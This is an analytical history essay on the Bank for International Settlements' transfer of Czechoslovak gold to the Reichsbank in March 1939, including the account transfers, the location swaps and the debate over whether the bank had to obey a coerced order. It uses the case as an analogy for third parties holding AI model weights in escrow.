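# The Bank for International Settlements and the 1939 transfer of Czechoslovak gold: a test case for trustees of AI weights

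## What was the BIS, and why did it hold Czechoslovak gold?

Seven governments founded the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) by treaty in 1930 to serve central banks. It is based in Basel, Switzerland. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the BIS carried out an order to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold held in London from the National Bank of Czechoslovakia to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The BIS now acknowledges that the order was given under duress.

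The episode bears on AI because some countries want a third party to hold AI model weights for them, so that nobody can cut them off from the models. Access to AI models was interrupted in 2026. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run it. This arrangement is usually called escrow, in which a third party holds an asset and releases it when agreed conditions are met. In AI escrow, the depositor is the developer or government that hands over the weights, and the beneficiary is a country entitled to receive or use them once the conditions are met.

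The third party might be a custodian, who physically keeps an asset for someone else, or a trustee, who is legally bound to use the asset for the beneficiaries' good, as an agreement directs. A custodian's job is to guard the vault and follow the account holder's orders, but a trustee who does only that may fail in its duty. In the 1930s the BIS was a trustee for some assets and simply a banker for others. The comparison with AI is an analogy, since gold bars and computer files behave differently, but it is useful because an invasion actually tested the BIS.

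### A bank for reparations

The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to pay reparations for the First World War, and the Young Plan was meant to settle those payments permanently. A conference at The Hague adopted the plan on 20 January 1930. On the same day, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom signed a convention with Switzerland that established the BIS there. The bank took over from the Agent General for Reparations, the official who had collected Germany's instalments and passed them on to the creditors. It opened on 17 May 1930.

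Borio and Toniolo (2006), in *One hundred and thirty years of central bank cooperation*, attribute the need for a bank to a plan to turn part of the German debt into long-term bonds. The creditor governments preferred large sums at once to small ones over decades, private bankers wanted the business of selling the bonds, and Germany wanted much of the money to come back as investment. But it is hard to make sovereign states pay their debts. An international bank could make repayment a little more likely by gathering information on Germany's finances and tying payment to new investment. If Germany defaulted anyway, the bank could serve as the bondholders' trustee and help them act together.

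Central bankers had their own plans for the BIS. Montagu Norman, the Governor of the Bank of England, had argued since 1921 that central banks should be independent of governments and should perform services for one another, including holding gold. The founding purposes of the BIS allowed for this. Besides acting as trustee or agent in international settlements, it was to promote cooperation among central banks and provide additional facilities for international financial operations.

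The reparations work lasted little more than a year. A one-year moratorium stopped the payments in July 1931, and the Lausanne Agreement of July 1932 cancelled them. The BIS's *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997) recounts that Germany suspended service on most of the foreign loans connected with reparations in 1934. Germany kept paying interest, however, on the investments that the BIS had made there under the Young Plan. In September 1939 these investments stood at 294 million Swiss gold francs (the bank's accounting unit, equal to about 0.29 grams of gold), or roughly $96 million, which was more than half of the bank's assets. This gave the BIS a financial reason to stay on good terms with Berlin, though the balance sheet cannot show whether that reason influenced anyone in March 1939.

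The BIS's remaining work was mostly banking and hosting the governors of the main central banks, who met in Basel every month. The BIS took deposits from central banks, traded gold and currencies for them, and settled international postal payments. It could not lend to governments or accept deposits from individuals.

The BIS also kept some work as a trustee, including for a loan that Austria had raised abroad in 1930. Austria paid the BIS, and the BIS made sure the bondholders got their money. The BIS's *Ninth Annual Report* (1939) describes what happened after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. The pledged revenues stopped passing through the trustee's account after April, and the monthly instalments stopped after May. For most of the foreign bondholders, the BIS had only enough to cover five-sixths of the interest due in July. It protested "emphatically" to the German government and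 reserved all the bondholders' rights. Germany declared that it did not recognise Austria's debts as its own, and offered bondholders a new German loan, in its own currency, in exchange for the old one. The protest failed, but the BIS had made it against one of its most powerful members because the loan agreement specified what the BIS owed and to whom.

### Owners and directors in 1939

The founding shareholders were the central banks of the six countries that had signed the convention with Switzerland, together with the US Federal Reserve, which did not take up its rights until 1994. Nineteen more European central banks joined within two years. Private investors could also own shares, but owning shares gave no right to vote. Each country's central bank, or a substitute institution, voted in proportion to the shares subscribed in that country.

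The voting list of May 1939 already reflects German expansion. The central banks of Britain, France, Belgium and Italy each had 19,772 of the 200,000 votes, while the Reichsbank had 23,772. The extra 4,000 votes equal the usual allotment of a smaller member. Austria's central bank is missing from the list, so Germany had presumably acquired its votes by annexing the country. Prague is still listed separately with 4,000 votes, above a note that the voting rights on the Czechoslovak shares were not yet determined.

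Shareholders had votes, but the directors controlled the BIS, according to the Bank of England's internal history of the war years. On 8 May 1939 there were seventeen directors: three each from France and Germany, two each from Britain, Italy, Belgium and Japan, and one each from Switzerland, Sweden and the Netherlands. Czechoslovakia had none. The Bank of England had nominated the chairman, Sir Otto Niemeyer, and Norman was also a director by right of office.

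The German seats belonged to Walther Funk, Hermann Schmitz and Kurt von Schröder. Funk had joined in January 1939, when he succeeded Hjalmar Schacht as head of the Reichsbank. He was also Germany's economics minister, which is hard to reconcile with Norman's idea of central banks as a profession apart from governments. Borio and Toniolo observe that some central banks in the 1930s became little more than government departments, and cite the Reichsbank as the extreme case. The executive in Basel was a separate body, with J. W. Beyen, a Dutch banker, as president, Roger Auboin, a Frenchman, as general manager, and Paul Hechler, a German, as assistant general manager.

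### How the BIS held gold without a vault

Central banks of the period kept gold as backing for their currencies and used it to pay one another. Gold is slow and expensive to ship, so they kept part of it in the cities where it changed hands. If two central banks both had gold in London, one could pay the other without any bars leaving the building. Nelson (2026), in *Where in the World Is All That Gold Stored?*, reports that more than 60 central banks still store gold at the Bank of England, whose nine vaults contain about 430,000 bars.

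The BIS offered its customers two ways of holding gold. Earmarked gold consisted of specific bars held in a vault for a named account holder, and the BIS had to return, on demand, the same bars the customer had deposited. A gold sight account gave the customer a claim to a certain weight of gold, which the BIS could meet with any bars of the same type.

In both cases the gold was held in the vaults of other central banks, in accounts under the BIS's name, because the BIS had nowhere to store it in Basel. The accounts at the Bank of England were numbered. A sub-account here means one of these numbered accounts that held gold belonging to a customer of the BIS.

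The National Bank in Prague owned the Czechoslovak gold, and the Bank of England held the bars in its London vault as custodian. The BIS in Basel was the National Bank's banker and, in the eyes of the Bank of England, the account holder. An order from Prague therefore had to go first to the BIS, which would check the signatures and, as a bank normally does after that check, carry out the instruction by issuing its own order to London. The Bank of England took its orders from the BIS and had no dealings with Prague over this account. According to the Bank of England, its staff were fairly sure that the BIS's No. 2 account was the Czechoslovak one, but they regarded the matter as none of their business. The BIS was thus responsible for knowing whose gold was in the vault, while the Bank of England was the one able to lock it.

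Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918 with almost no reserves. The Czech National Bank's *Establishment of the National Bank of Czechoslovakia* describes how citizens donated gold to a national fund and lent the state precious metals in exchange for bonds. Ten tonnes came from the liquidation of the Austro-Hungarian central bank. By the end of 1925 the reserve was just under 41 tonnes, and the Czech National Bank's *The CNB's gold* puts it at 96.6 tonnes before the Second World War.

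During the 1930s the Czechoslovak government moved much of its gold abroad, partly for commercial reasons but mainly because of the threat from Germany, which bordered the country on several sides. An army that took Prague would also take any gold held there. London was out of the German army's reach, and gold held in the BIS's name was also immune by treaty from seizure by governments. Spreading the gold across several places limited the loss if one of them failed. Other countries reached the same conclusion a little later, and between June 1938 and June 1940 the BIS helped to ship more than 140 tonnes of gold from Europe to New York, mostly for European central banks.

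Czechoslovakia's postwar claims give an idea of how widely its gold was spread. The figures below, from Michálek's *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak monetary gold* (2017), cover the main holdings that Germany eventually took and exclude the gold that escaped.

| Where the gold lay | Held through | Bars | Pure gold (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, London | BIS | 1,845 | 23,087 |
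| Bern | BIS | 125 | 1,486 |
| Brussels | BIS | 47 | 580 |
| Swiss National Bank | direct deposit | 921 | 11,218 |
| Prague | the National Bank itself | coins | 6,376 |

The London gold was a large item for the BIS as well. At the end of 1938 the bank's books listed earmarked gold worth 292 million Swiss gold francs, or about 85 tonnes. If Prague's 23 tonnes were already in the account, they made up more than a quarter of the total.

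Spreading gold across borders helps protect it from an enemy who tries to reach the vault, but does much less against one who reaches the people entitled to give orders about the gold, who in this case worked in Prague.

### Two meanings of neutrality

The idea that an international bank could stand above politics is older than the BIS. In 1892 Julius Wolff, a professor at Breslau, proposed a joint institution of the central banks in a neutral country. After the financial crisis of 1907, the Italian statesman Luigi Luzzatti called for an international body to arrange gold loans between central banks in a technical, apolitical way. Norman shared this ideal. When he wrote to the British finance minister in June 1939, he distinguished the board members from the "(neutral) President and his Executive".

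"Neutral" can mean two things here. Procedural neutrality means applying the same rule to every formally valid order, whatever the politics behind it. A bank that is neutral in this sense checks the signatures on German and Czechoslovak orders with equal care, then carries out both. Neutrality toward beneficiaries means giving each beneficiary what the agreement promises, whoever applies pressure. It requires the holder to check not only the paperwork but also whether the party entitled to the asset is really getting the benefit of it.

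When a free central bank orders its gold moved, obeying the order gives the owner what it wants. That stops being true when somebody else gains control of the owner's signature. A procedurally neutral bank then becomes useful to whoever has that control, and refusing the order means making a political judgment, which the founders had hoped to keep out of the BIS. Borio and Toniolo, one of them an economist at the BIS, conclude that the governors' supposed freedom from political interference there was largely an illusion.

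### From Munich to the occupation of Prague

During 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. The crisis led central banks to withdraw money and gold from the BIS in rapid succession from the week of 5 September, and some emptied their deposits. Earmarked gold at the BIS fell by a fifth that month, from 332 million Swiss gold francs to 266 million.

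At Munich on 30 September, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could have the Sudetenland. Czechoslovakia, which had no part in the talks, accepted the agreement. Deposits flowed back to the BIS as the fear of war receded.

The National Bank lost gold as a direct result of the agreement. Czechoslovak banknotes had been circulating in the lost territory, and the Reichsbank demanded the gold that it said had backed them. On this ground Germany received the bars in Bern and Brussels and those at the Swiss National Bank, about 13 tonnes in all. It obtained this gold from third countries through orders that the Czechoslovak central bank itself sent to the BIS and the Swiss, and both complied. Michálek recounts that Czechoslovakia argued in 1948 that the demand was itself proof of pressure, since it followed from the occupation of the Sudetenland.

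The rest of the state lasted less than six months. With Hitler's encouragement, Slovakia declared independence on 14 March 1939, and German troops occupied Prague the next day. The 1,845 bars were still in London, but the officials who could sign orders to transfer them were now working in occupied Prague.

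## How did the gold pass from Prague's account to the Reichsbank?

On Saturday, 18 March 1939, three days into the occupation, the National Bank of Czechoslovakia signed an order for the BIS to move 23,087 kg of gold in London from Prague's account to the Reichsbank. Michálek names the signatories as František Peroutka, the bank's general director, and Josef Malík, who ran its foreign currency department. The same day, the National Bank also tried to move the gold it held directly at the Bank of England, but the British government had frozen it.

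The bank that gave the order was legally the same bank that had deposited the gold and owned the account. A decree of 31 March renamed it the National Bank for Bohemia and Moravia and confined it to the occupied territory, but did not take effect until 7 April. In June 1939 a correspondent of the Financial Times passed on a rumour that Germans had signed the order in place of the usual officials. The names that Michálek gives do not support the rumour, because they are those of the bank's own senior staff.

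### The evidence of coercion

The best evidence that Malík and Peroutka signed under pressure is that Malík said so in a letter to the president of the BIS on 13 October 1939, after escaping to Paris. The president acknowledged the letter on 29 October. Malík had a reason to excuse himself, but he wrote from safety, only seven months after the event and long before Czechoslovakia had a restitution claim to support. He was dead by 1948, when the Czechoslovak government submitted the correspondence to the Tripartite Commission, which Britain, France and the United States had set up to return looted gold.

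The form of the pressure is less clear. Michálek describes a written German order for the gold coins that the National Bank kept in Prague. On 10 June 1940 Neurath, the head of the occupation administration, told the Czech prime minister that this gold had to go to Berlin, and referred to events that had led to the arrest of two National Bank officials. Michálek cites no such document for the London gold. The commission asked for testimony from the people who had received the order to transfer it, which suggests that the Germans gave the order orally.

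In May 1948 a Czechoslovak delegate named Hollmann told the commission's technical adviser that the National Bank had quietly let British diplomats in Prague know that the order was forced. If so, the bank was trying to stop its own order. However, Hollmann was speaking nine years later, for a government that wanted its gold back.

Morgenthau's *Diary, Book 199* (1939), a volume of the US Treasury Secretary's papers, includes an outsider's account. In a cable of 24 June, Butterworth, who covered financial affairs at the US embassy in London, wrote that shortly after entering Prague the Germans "had the Czech National Bank officials sign the necessary papers". He treated this as common knowledge and gave no source.

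In some modern retellings, armed soldiers enter the National Bank and the directors sign under threat of death. That may have happened, but neither Michálek nor Butterworth mentions soldiers in the building or a death threat. The case for duress is strong even without these details, because a foreign army had occupied the city three days earlier and the order handed the country's reserves to the occupying power's central bank.

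### Two accounts in the same name

Since 18 March was a Saturday, the BIS had one full working day before its own order reached London. It doubted whether Prague was acting freely, and its managers disagreed about whether to wait, but it went ahead.

On Tuesday 21 March the BIS asked the Bank of England to move about £5.6 million of gold from the BIS's No. 2 account to its No. 17 account. According to the Bank of England, staff did this that day and moved a small additional amount on the 22nd. They believed No. 17 was a Reichsbank account, but were not sure at the time.

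The transfer was a change in a ledger. Both accounts were in the BIS's name, so for the Bank of England the account holder stayed the same. The treaty immunity that had attracted Prague to the BIS now protected the same bars for the Reichsbank.

On Friday 24 March the BIS wrote to Prague to confirm that it had carried out the order. By the end of that day the Reichsbank had apparently parted with about three-quarters of the gold.

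### How gold in London became gold in Berlin

Keeping the gold in London was risky for Germany, because Britain had just frozen other Czechoslovak assets and could try to freeze German ones if war came. According to the Bank of England, the Reichsbank had disposed of everything in the No. 17 account by 31 March. It exchanged about £4 million of the gold with the central banks of Belgium and the Netherlands for gold held elsewhere, and sold the rest in London for pounds.

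The exchanges with the Belgians and the Dutch were location swaps, in which two holders trade gold in one city for about the same weight of gold in another. Each holder gets gold where it wants it without having to ship or insure any.

The National Bank of Czechoslovakia had used this method itself. According to the BIS's *Note on gold shipments and gold exchanges* (1997), in July 1938 it gave the BIS 120 bars in Bern and received 120 bars in Brussels. The BIS got the Brussels bars from the Reichsbank on the same day in exchange for the Bern bars, so the two central banks had in effect swapped gold through the BIS.

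Eight months later the Reichsbank made four much larger swaps with the BIS in two days:

| Date | Reichsbank gave in London | Reichsbank received |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | 287 bars (3,593 kg) | 308 bars (3,600 kg) in Amsterdam |
| 23 March | 286 bars (3,593 kg) | 289 bars (3,592 kg) in Brussels |
| 24 March | 400 bars (5,000 kg) | 403 bars (5,001 kg) in Amsterdam |
| 24 March | 399 bars (4,994 kg) | 400 bars (5,011 kg) in Brussels |
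| Total | 1,372 bars (17,180 kg) | 1,400 bars (17,204 kg) |

The BIS's list does not label the London bars as Czechoslovak. The evidence that they were Czechoslovak is the dates, the place, the weights, and the BIS's matching swaps with the Belgian and Dutch central banks on the same two days.

In the Dutch swaps, the Reichsbank gave up 287 bars in London on 23 March, and the Dutch central bank received 287 bars there with exactly the same total weight. The Dutch gave up 308 bars in Amsterdam, and the Reichsbank received 308. The BIS was the intermediary and kept nothing. But on the same day the Belgians supplied only 249 of the 289 bars that the Reichsbank received in Brussels. The BIS seems to have added 40 bars of its own and kept 40 of the London bars in exchange.

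The Belgians and the Dutch had an obvious reason to agree, the same one that had led Prague to keep gold in London.

The BIS routinely carried out location swaps, but the volume on 23 and 24 March 1939 was exceptional. From June 1938 to August 1939, the bank gave out 74 tonnes of gold in such swaps, nearly 34 of them on those two days, counting the German, Belgian and Dutch sides separately.

The Reichsbank then brought much of its new gold to Germany. On 1 April, 711 bars left Amsterdam for Berlin, the same number and total weight that it had received there in the swaps. Another 432 bars left Brussels between 1 and 3 April. Together, the 1,143 bars weighed 13,973 kg, three-fifths as much as the gold that Prague had lost. They were different bars from the ones in Prague's account. Those had changed hands in London, and most of them now belonged to the Belgian and Dutch central banks.

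The Reichsbank could have shipped gold straight from London to Berlin. The BIS sent 10.5 tonnes that way for it in July and August 1939. But swaps were faster and made the transfer much harder to undo. After 24 March, anyone who wanted to seize the Czechoslovak bars in London would have had to take most of them from two friendly central banks that had exchanged their own gold for them. There is no direct evidence that the Reichsbank chose swaps for this reason.

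The bars the Reichsbank sold in London brought in pounds, which Germany could spend abroad. Michálek reports that the German officials who later controlled the National Bank closely watched its gold and foreign currency, because the Reich needed both to pay for purchases in other countries.

### What Prague received

On paper, Prague still had its gold. On 15 May the Reichsbank opened an account called "Sonderlagerung" (special storage) for the National Bank and entered 1,845 bars in it, weighing 23,087.304 kg. It confirmed receipt by letter on 12 June.

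If the Bank of England is right about 31 March, the Reichsbank no longer had those bars when it opened the account. Instead of specific bars in a vault, Prague now had the Reichsbank's word that it owed Prague the equivalent. The Czechoslovak government later told the Tripartite Commission that the National Bank had treated the deposit as its own property but had not known what was really happening to the gold.

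The National Bank also had to sell the Reichsbank 1,034 of the deposit's 1,845 bars, or 12.8 tonnes, between April 1939 and May 1940, for about 35.5 million Reichsmarks. The money paid for imports. According to the Czechoslovak government, most of these were for German firms and German residents, so the gold was covering some of the costs of the occupation.

### Do the figures agree?

Michálek counts the gold in bars and kilograms, while the Bank of England counts it in pounds sterling. Comparing the two requires the 1939 price of gold, which can be estimated from their own figures. The Bank of England mentions a £420,000 shipment of BIS gold to New York at the beginning of June. The BIS lists a matching shipment of 141 bars, weighing 1,760 kg, which left London on 3 June. At 31.1035 grams to the troy ounce, that is about 56,600 ounces, which gives a price of about £7.42 an ounce.

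The calculation for the Czechoslovak gold is then:

23,087.304 kg ÷ 0.0311035 kg per ounce ≈ 742,270 ounces

742,270 ounces × £7.42 ≈ £5.51 million

This is about £90,000 less than the Bank of England's £5.6 million, a difference of under 2%, or roughly 30 bars. Rounding might explain the gap. If the June shipment was really worth £425,000, the price comes to £7.51 and the total to £5.57 million, which rounds to £5.6 million. The small further amount of 22 March is harder to account for. Either the £5.6 million already includes it, or a few bars moved in addition to the 1,845.

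The same price gives a breakdown of where the gold went:

| Destination of the London bars | Bars | Fine gold (kg) | Value at £7.42 an ounce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian and Dutch central banks | 1,332 | 16,677 | £3.98 million |
| Apparently kept by the BIS | 40 | 503 | £0.12 million |
| Remainder, sold in London | 473 | 5,907 | £1.41 million |
| Total | 1,845 | 23,087 | £5.51 million |

The figure in the top line is very close to the "about £4 million" that the Bank of England gives for the Belgians and the Dutch. This is the best reason to think that the swaps in the BIS's list involved the Czechoslovak gold. The figure for sales in London is less certain because it is the remainder.

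Newspapers in 1939 valued the transfer at £5 million or £6 million, and Butterworth also gave £6 million. At £7.42 an ounce, those sums equal 21 and 25 tonnes. Both seem to be rough estimates of the same 23 tonnes. Butterworth had also heard that the Germans obtained several million pounds' worth of other assets that Prague held through the BIS in Switzerland or elsewhere. This may be a garbled reference to the gold that Germany had demanded after Munich.

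The March order left some gold in Prague's account. A Czechoslovak finance ministry report of 1955, which Michálek summarises, puts the gold held in London through the BIS at 28,309 kg. That is 5,222 kg more than the 23,087 kg covered by the March order. The BIS's list shows exactly this weight leaving London on 24 August 1939 for the National Bank's account, about half to Bern and half to Amsterdam.

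### When did the transfer happen?

In the cable of 24 June, Butterworth described "considerable confusion" about the date. He understood that the Germans had not asked for all the assets at once. British officials gave him the impression that the first release came at almost the same time as the first French approach to London, on 24 March. The French thought there had still been time to act, but admitted that a quarter of the assets had gone by about then. According to Butterworth, the overwhelming majority had gone by the time the BIS's directors met at the end of the month.

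The Bank of England dates almost the whole transfer to 21 March. According to The Independent, its account comes from an internal history that officials wrote in 1950, 11 years after the transfer. But the Bank operated the accounts, whereas Butterworth reconstructed events from people who had reasons to shift the blame. The swaps also support the Bank's date, since the Reichsbank could hardly have traded 573 bars on 23 March if it was still waiting for them.

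Some of the confusion may come from mixing up two events. The gold left Prague's account on 21 and 22 March, then left the Reichsbank's account in stages. The Reichsbank had swapped about 31% of the bars by the end of 23 March and about 74% by the end of the 24th. A French official who had heard that a quarter was gone may have heard about these swaps. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the French figure with the Bank of England's.

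People close to the transfer also gave wrong information. On the afternoon of 21 March, the day of the transfer, Butterworth visited the British Treasury and asked about a report that the Germans had found the National Bank's vaults empty. An official telephoned Cameron Cobbold, Norman's alternate on the BIS board, at the Bank of England. Cobbold said that as far as the Bank knew, most of the gold had been in Prague when the Germans arrived. In fact, about 55 tonnes had been at the Bank of England, roughly half of it in the BIS's name.

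The public learned of the transfer only on 19 May. On 27 May the Daily Herald wrote that everyone in the City "who ought to know" believed the gold was still in the Bank of England's vaults. On 30 May the Financial News wrongly reported that it had moved in early May.

Reporters had found no trace of the transfer. The Daily Mail's City editor pointed out that neither the Bank of England's returns nor the bullion export figures showed any shipment to Germany or Switzerland. The Financial Times checked the BIS's monthly balance sheets for March, April and May and found no change large enough to match the transfer. It was worth about 80 million Swiss gold francs, which would have been hard to miss in a balance sheet of 576 million.

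The transfer left no trace in the export figures because the swaps did not require any gold to leave London. Nor did it change the BIS's own assets, since the earmarked gold only moved from one customer to another. The Daily Herald's informants may have been right that many of the bars were still in the vaults, but by then the bars belonged to someone else.

### The Sudeten gold

After Munich, the Reichsbank had already claimed the "Sudeten gold" as backing for Czechoslovak banknotes. The BIS held about 2.1 tonnes of this gold, or about a sixth, and the Swiss National Bank held about 11.2 tonnes. The BIS also handled all of the gold that the Reichsbank received in London.

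Michálek's figures for the separate holdings add up to 13,284 kg, but his overall total appears as 14,563 kg in one place and 14,536 kg in another. The two totals probably differ because two digits were swapped. Both exceed the sum of the holdings by about 1.3 tonnes, which neither the BIS nor the Swiss holdings explain.

Malík and Veněk, the general director's deputy, went to Berlin to negotiate. The National Bank argued that it owed the Reichsbank nothing for the banknotes, and that if it did, it should not have to pay in gold, but it lost on both points. These talks had begun by October 1938, before the German army was in Prague, when the National Bank could still in principle have refused. The Czechoslovak government later argued that it had no real alternative, because after Munich, refusing would have left it isolated.

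The date of the Sudeten transfer is uncertain. The Czechoslovak government dated it to March 1939, and the BIS's list suggests that at least part of the gold had changed hands by the 23rd of that month. On that day 125 bars were shipped from Bern to New York on the liner Manhattan, and the Sudeten gold in Bern also consisted of 125 bars. Michálek gives the weight of the Sudeten bars as 1,486.35684 kg, and the BIS gives the weight of its shipment as 1,468.35684 kg. The figures are identical except that two digits are swapped, so these were almost certainly the same bars.

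The BIS was shipping the gold for its own account. It had presumably acquired the gold from the Reichsbank, either by buying it or as payment of a debt. If so, gold that Prague had entrusted to the BIS was on its way across the Atlantic as the BIS's own property eight days after the occupation.

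## Was the BIS bound to obey the order?

J. W. Beyen, the president of the BIS, thought the bank was bound to obey the order. He explained why in an interview published on 31 May 1939 by a Paris financial paper, the Agence Économique et Financière. The British press had broken the story twelve days earlier and by then was attacking the bank almost daily.

### Beyen's defence

Beyen called the transfer a purely technical matter and regretted that it had become political. The Auckland Star's *Czech Gold* (1939) carried a short cable version of the interview, but the London clippings in *Diary, Book 199* report more of his argument. He said the gold belonged to the National Bank of Czechoslovakia, so the BIS only had to check that the order was valid. Swiss law, he argued, did not require it to ask whether the order was legitimate. He said that whether Germany had put pressure on the National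 Bank was none of the BIS's business, and that the BIS had no means of finding out. He added that nobody else had claimed the gold, and that nobody had put pressure on the BIS, which would have stopped any such attempt immediately.

The day before, the BIS had given a slightly different account. Associated Press reported from Basel that the BIS had "been forced" to authorise the transfer by an official demand from "the new administration" of the National Bank, and had only verified the signature. "Forced" presumably meant that banking duty left it no choice. "New administration" is harder to reconcile with the defence, which depends on the customer who ordered the transfer being the same customer who had deposited the gold.

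Lord Wardington, a banker with no connection to the case, gave the fullest version of the defence in the House of Lords on 11 July (Hansard, 1939). He said that he had no inside knowledge and was speaking only from banking principle. He argued that a bank must carry out its customer's instructions however much it dislikes their purpose. During the General Strike of 1926, a Cabinet minister had asked him whether the banks should refuse to release the trade unions' deposits, on the grounds that the unions were using the money against the country's interests. Wardington answered that this was impossible, and the banks paid out. He argued that the public would stop trusting banks if they started withholding money for political reasons.

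The BIS had more to fear from this than an ordinary bank, because its depositors were the central banks of countries that might soon be fighting one another. If it had refused Prague's order, each of them would have had to consider which of its own orders the BIS might one day refuse. The Spectator (1939) wrote that it was hard to see how the BIS could have acted differently without causing an internal quarrel that might have destroyed it. But obeying could also cause such a quarrel. According to the Financial News, during a 1937 dispute over whether a German should become general manager, the Bank of France had threatened to withdraw its deposits, which would have forced the BIS to close.

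On duress, Wardington argued that the officials in Prague could resign or carry on as best they could under the Germans. They carried on and signed, so the BIS had to honour their signatures. He compared their position to that of a German Jewish refugee who signs, possibly under compulsion, an irrevocable order giving his London assets to Nazi nominees, then reaches London and asks his bank to ignore it. Wardington thought the bank would have to refuse and tell the man to seek a court injunction.

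This comparison helps the BIS less than it seems to. The refugee has a remedy if he reaches a court before his assets are gone. Josef Malík, who signed the order for Prague, got as far as Paris, but his letter from there is dated almost seven months after the transfer.

### The Austrian precedent

The US diplomat Butterworth conceded that Beyen had tradition and "Austria and other precedents" behind him. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the Bank of England handed over the gold it held in the name of Austrian banks, as Time's *Foreign News* reported a year later. If the Bank of England had accepted that an occupied country's bankers could still give orders, Beyen had some reason to think he should accept it too.

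But by the time Prague's order arrived, Britain already regretted the Austrian precedent. British owners of Austrian bonds had struggled to get their money once Germany held the assets. On 16 March 1939 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir John Simon, told the House of Commons that the government had asked the Bank of England to consult it before making any exceptional transfers of Czechoslovak gold or balances. The British Treasury wanted to keep something to bargain with, and it told Butterworth that it did not want to repeat its experience over Austria. Even without knowing this motive, Beyen could see that the freeze was now the most recent precedent.

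Not every bank had complied in the Austrian case either. Lord Strabolgi, an opposition peer who spoke before Wardington in the Hansard debate, said that London banks had refused requests from Austrian directors whose businesses the Nazis had taken over, on the ground that the directors were not free agents. The Financial News wrote that the German authorities had never gone to court in England to obtain the Austrian assets that some British banks still held. If so, the banks that refused had faced no legal consequences for it in over a year.

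Strabolgi's other two examples are weaker. British banks had kept the deposits of Russian banks, but the Lord Chancellor objected that those Russian banks no longer existed. Martins Bank had withheld £1.25 million belonging to the Bank of Spain during the Spanish Civil War, when two sides claimed to represent the Bank of Spain. A bank with two claimants has an ordinary commercial reason to wait for a court ruling, because it might otherwise have to pay twice. This explains why Beyen stressed that nobody else had claimed the gold. In March 1939 there was no Czechoslovak government in exile and no rival board of the National Bank.

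### Was the BIS allowed to wait?

If Beyen was right that Swiss law did not require the BIS to look behind a valid signature, a court would probably not have held the bank liable for obeying the order. But his critics were asking whether the bank could have delayed, and his point does not show that a court would have held it liable for waiting a week or two. The Times supported Beyen and went further, arguing that because the BIS had no obligation to ask questions, it had to carry out the order unless a government told it otherwise. The newspaper cited no rule to support that inference.

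Even the governing law was less simple than Beyen made it sound. When a member of parliament asked which law applied to the BIS, Simon referred him to the Hague convention of 1930 and the charter that Switzerland had granted under it. Simon added that the bank no doubt acted on "what it understands to be its legal obligations" (Hansard, 1939), which left open whether it had understood them correctly.

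Waiting would have been cheap. The gold was earmarked, so it earned no interest and was in no danger in London. The next board meeting was about ten days away. Suppose that the order had been perfectly genuine and that the National Bank had later demanded compensation for the delay at 4% a year:

£5.5 million × 0.04 × 10/365 ≈ £6,000

That is roughly a tenth of one percent of the value of the gold. If the order was not genuine, the customer could lose all of the gold if the BIS obeyed it, and the Reichsbank's swaps of 23 and 24 March quickly made the loss hard to reverse. The 4% rate is an assumption, but no plausible rate would change the comparison. A much better objection to waiting is that the BIS would have shown Berlin, and every other depositor, that it was prepared to question orders.

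Beyen was right that the BIS had little means of investigating. If he had telephoned Prague, he would have reached the same officials, under the same occupation. But this was a reason to refer the decision to somebody else, as some of his contemporaries suggested. The Financial News understood that French interests had wanted to wait for a court ruling. Banking circles in Paris thought the BIS should have taken the question to the tribunal at The Hague, since the bank had come out of the Young Plan, which provided for arbitration.

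The BIS could have found grounds for doubt other than duress. A correspondent of the Financial Times pointed out that the National Bank had been the central bank of a whole country, which had since split in two, so part of the gold presumably belonged to the Slovaks, and the BIS had acted on the instructions of only one of the successors. Michálek adds that the Slovak government created its own central bank on 4 April, two weeks after the transfer, and tried to obtain a share of the old bank's gold and foreign currency, but the Germans refused to discuss it. Slovakia therefore did become a rival claimant, although there is no sign that it approached the BIS.

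In May the BIS was unsure who could cast the National Bank's votes as a shareholder, although in March it had been sure enough about who could dispose of the National Bank's gold. The Financial News reported that Beyen cast the votes himself, provisionally, which fits the note on the BIS's own voting list.

The defence also covers less than Beyen implied. Prague's order required only a transfer from its account to the Reichsbank's. The swaps that followed were separate transactions that the BIS arranged as intermediary. A bank may have to carry out a customer's order to move the customer's own property, but finding another party to trade with is a service it can decline to provide. By the second day of swaps, the French had been objecting for two days.

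### Who decided in Basel?

Butterworth's account of the decision is the most detailed from the time. In the cable in *Diary, Book 199*, he wrote that when the first request reached Basel, Roger Auboin, the French general manager, wanted to delay, but Beyen, supported by the German manager, wanted to honour it. Auboin then reportedly contacted Pierre Fournier, the Governor of the Bank of France. Butterworth wrote three months later and did not name his sources. The French foreign minister, Georges Bonnet, gave a similar account to a parliamentary committee on 21 June, saying that Beyen himself had made the transfer.

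Montagu Norman believed that Beyen had the power to do this alone. On 22 March Fournier proposed a joint request to Beyen to transfer no Czechoslovak assets until the next board meeting. Norman declined because, in the Bank of England's summary of his reasons, such decisions lay "entirely within the President's jurisdiction". Norman was a founder and director of the BIS and knew its rules well, but he was also defending a decision not to intervene. His opinion concerns the president's powers, and nothing in it suggests that Beyen was forbidden to consult the board first.

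Norman's view is compatible with the directors' control of the BIS if they set policy and left individual transactions to the president. A transfer between two customers' accounts would not normally have needed the board's attention. The bank's statutes allowed the board to appoint an executive committee, but in 1942 central bankers were still debating whether to set one up. Beyen therefore seems to have had no smaller body to consult between monthly board meetings in March 1939. He could have telephoned directors, however, and Butterworth left open the possibility that some of them had informally agreed to the release.

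Butterworth, the Bank of England and the newspaper reports of Beyen's interview do not mention any legal advice that the BIS took before the transfer. Beyen may still have taken advice, since banks seldom publicise their lawyers' opinions, though an opinion that supported him would have been useful in May.

The board would probably not have refused the order. On the membership of May 1939, seven of the seventeen directors were German, Italian or Japanese and two were British. Together they made up a majority, and Norman's reply to Fournier suggests that he would not have voted to block the order. This is speculation, since the board might have tried to avoid a vote. By the time the directors met at the end of March, most of the gold had gone. Fournier protested vigorously, but those who told Butterworth about it thought that he was mainly protecting himself against criticism at home. Lord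 Templemore, speaking for the British government in the Lords, pointed out that, on Bonnet's own account, the French protest had come after the event.

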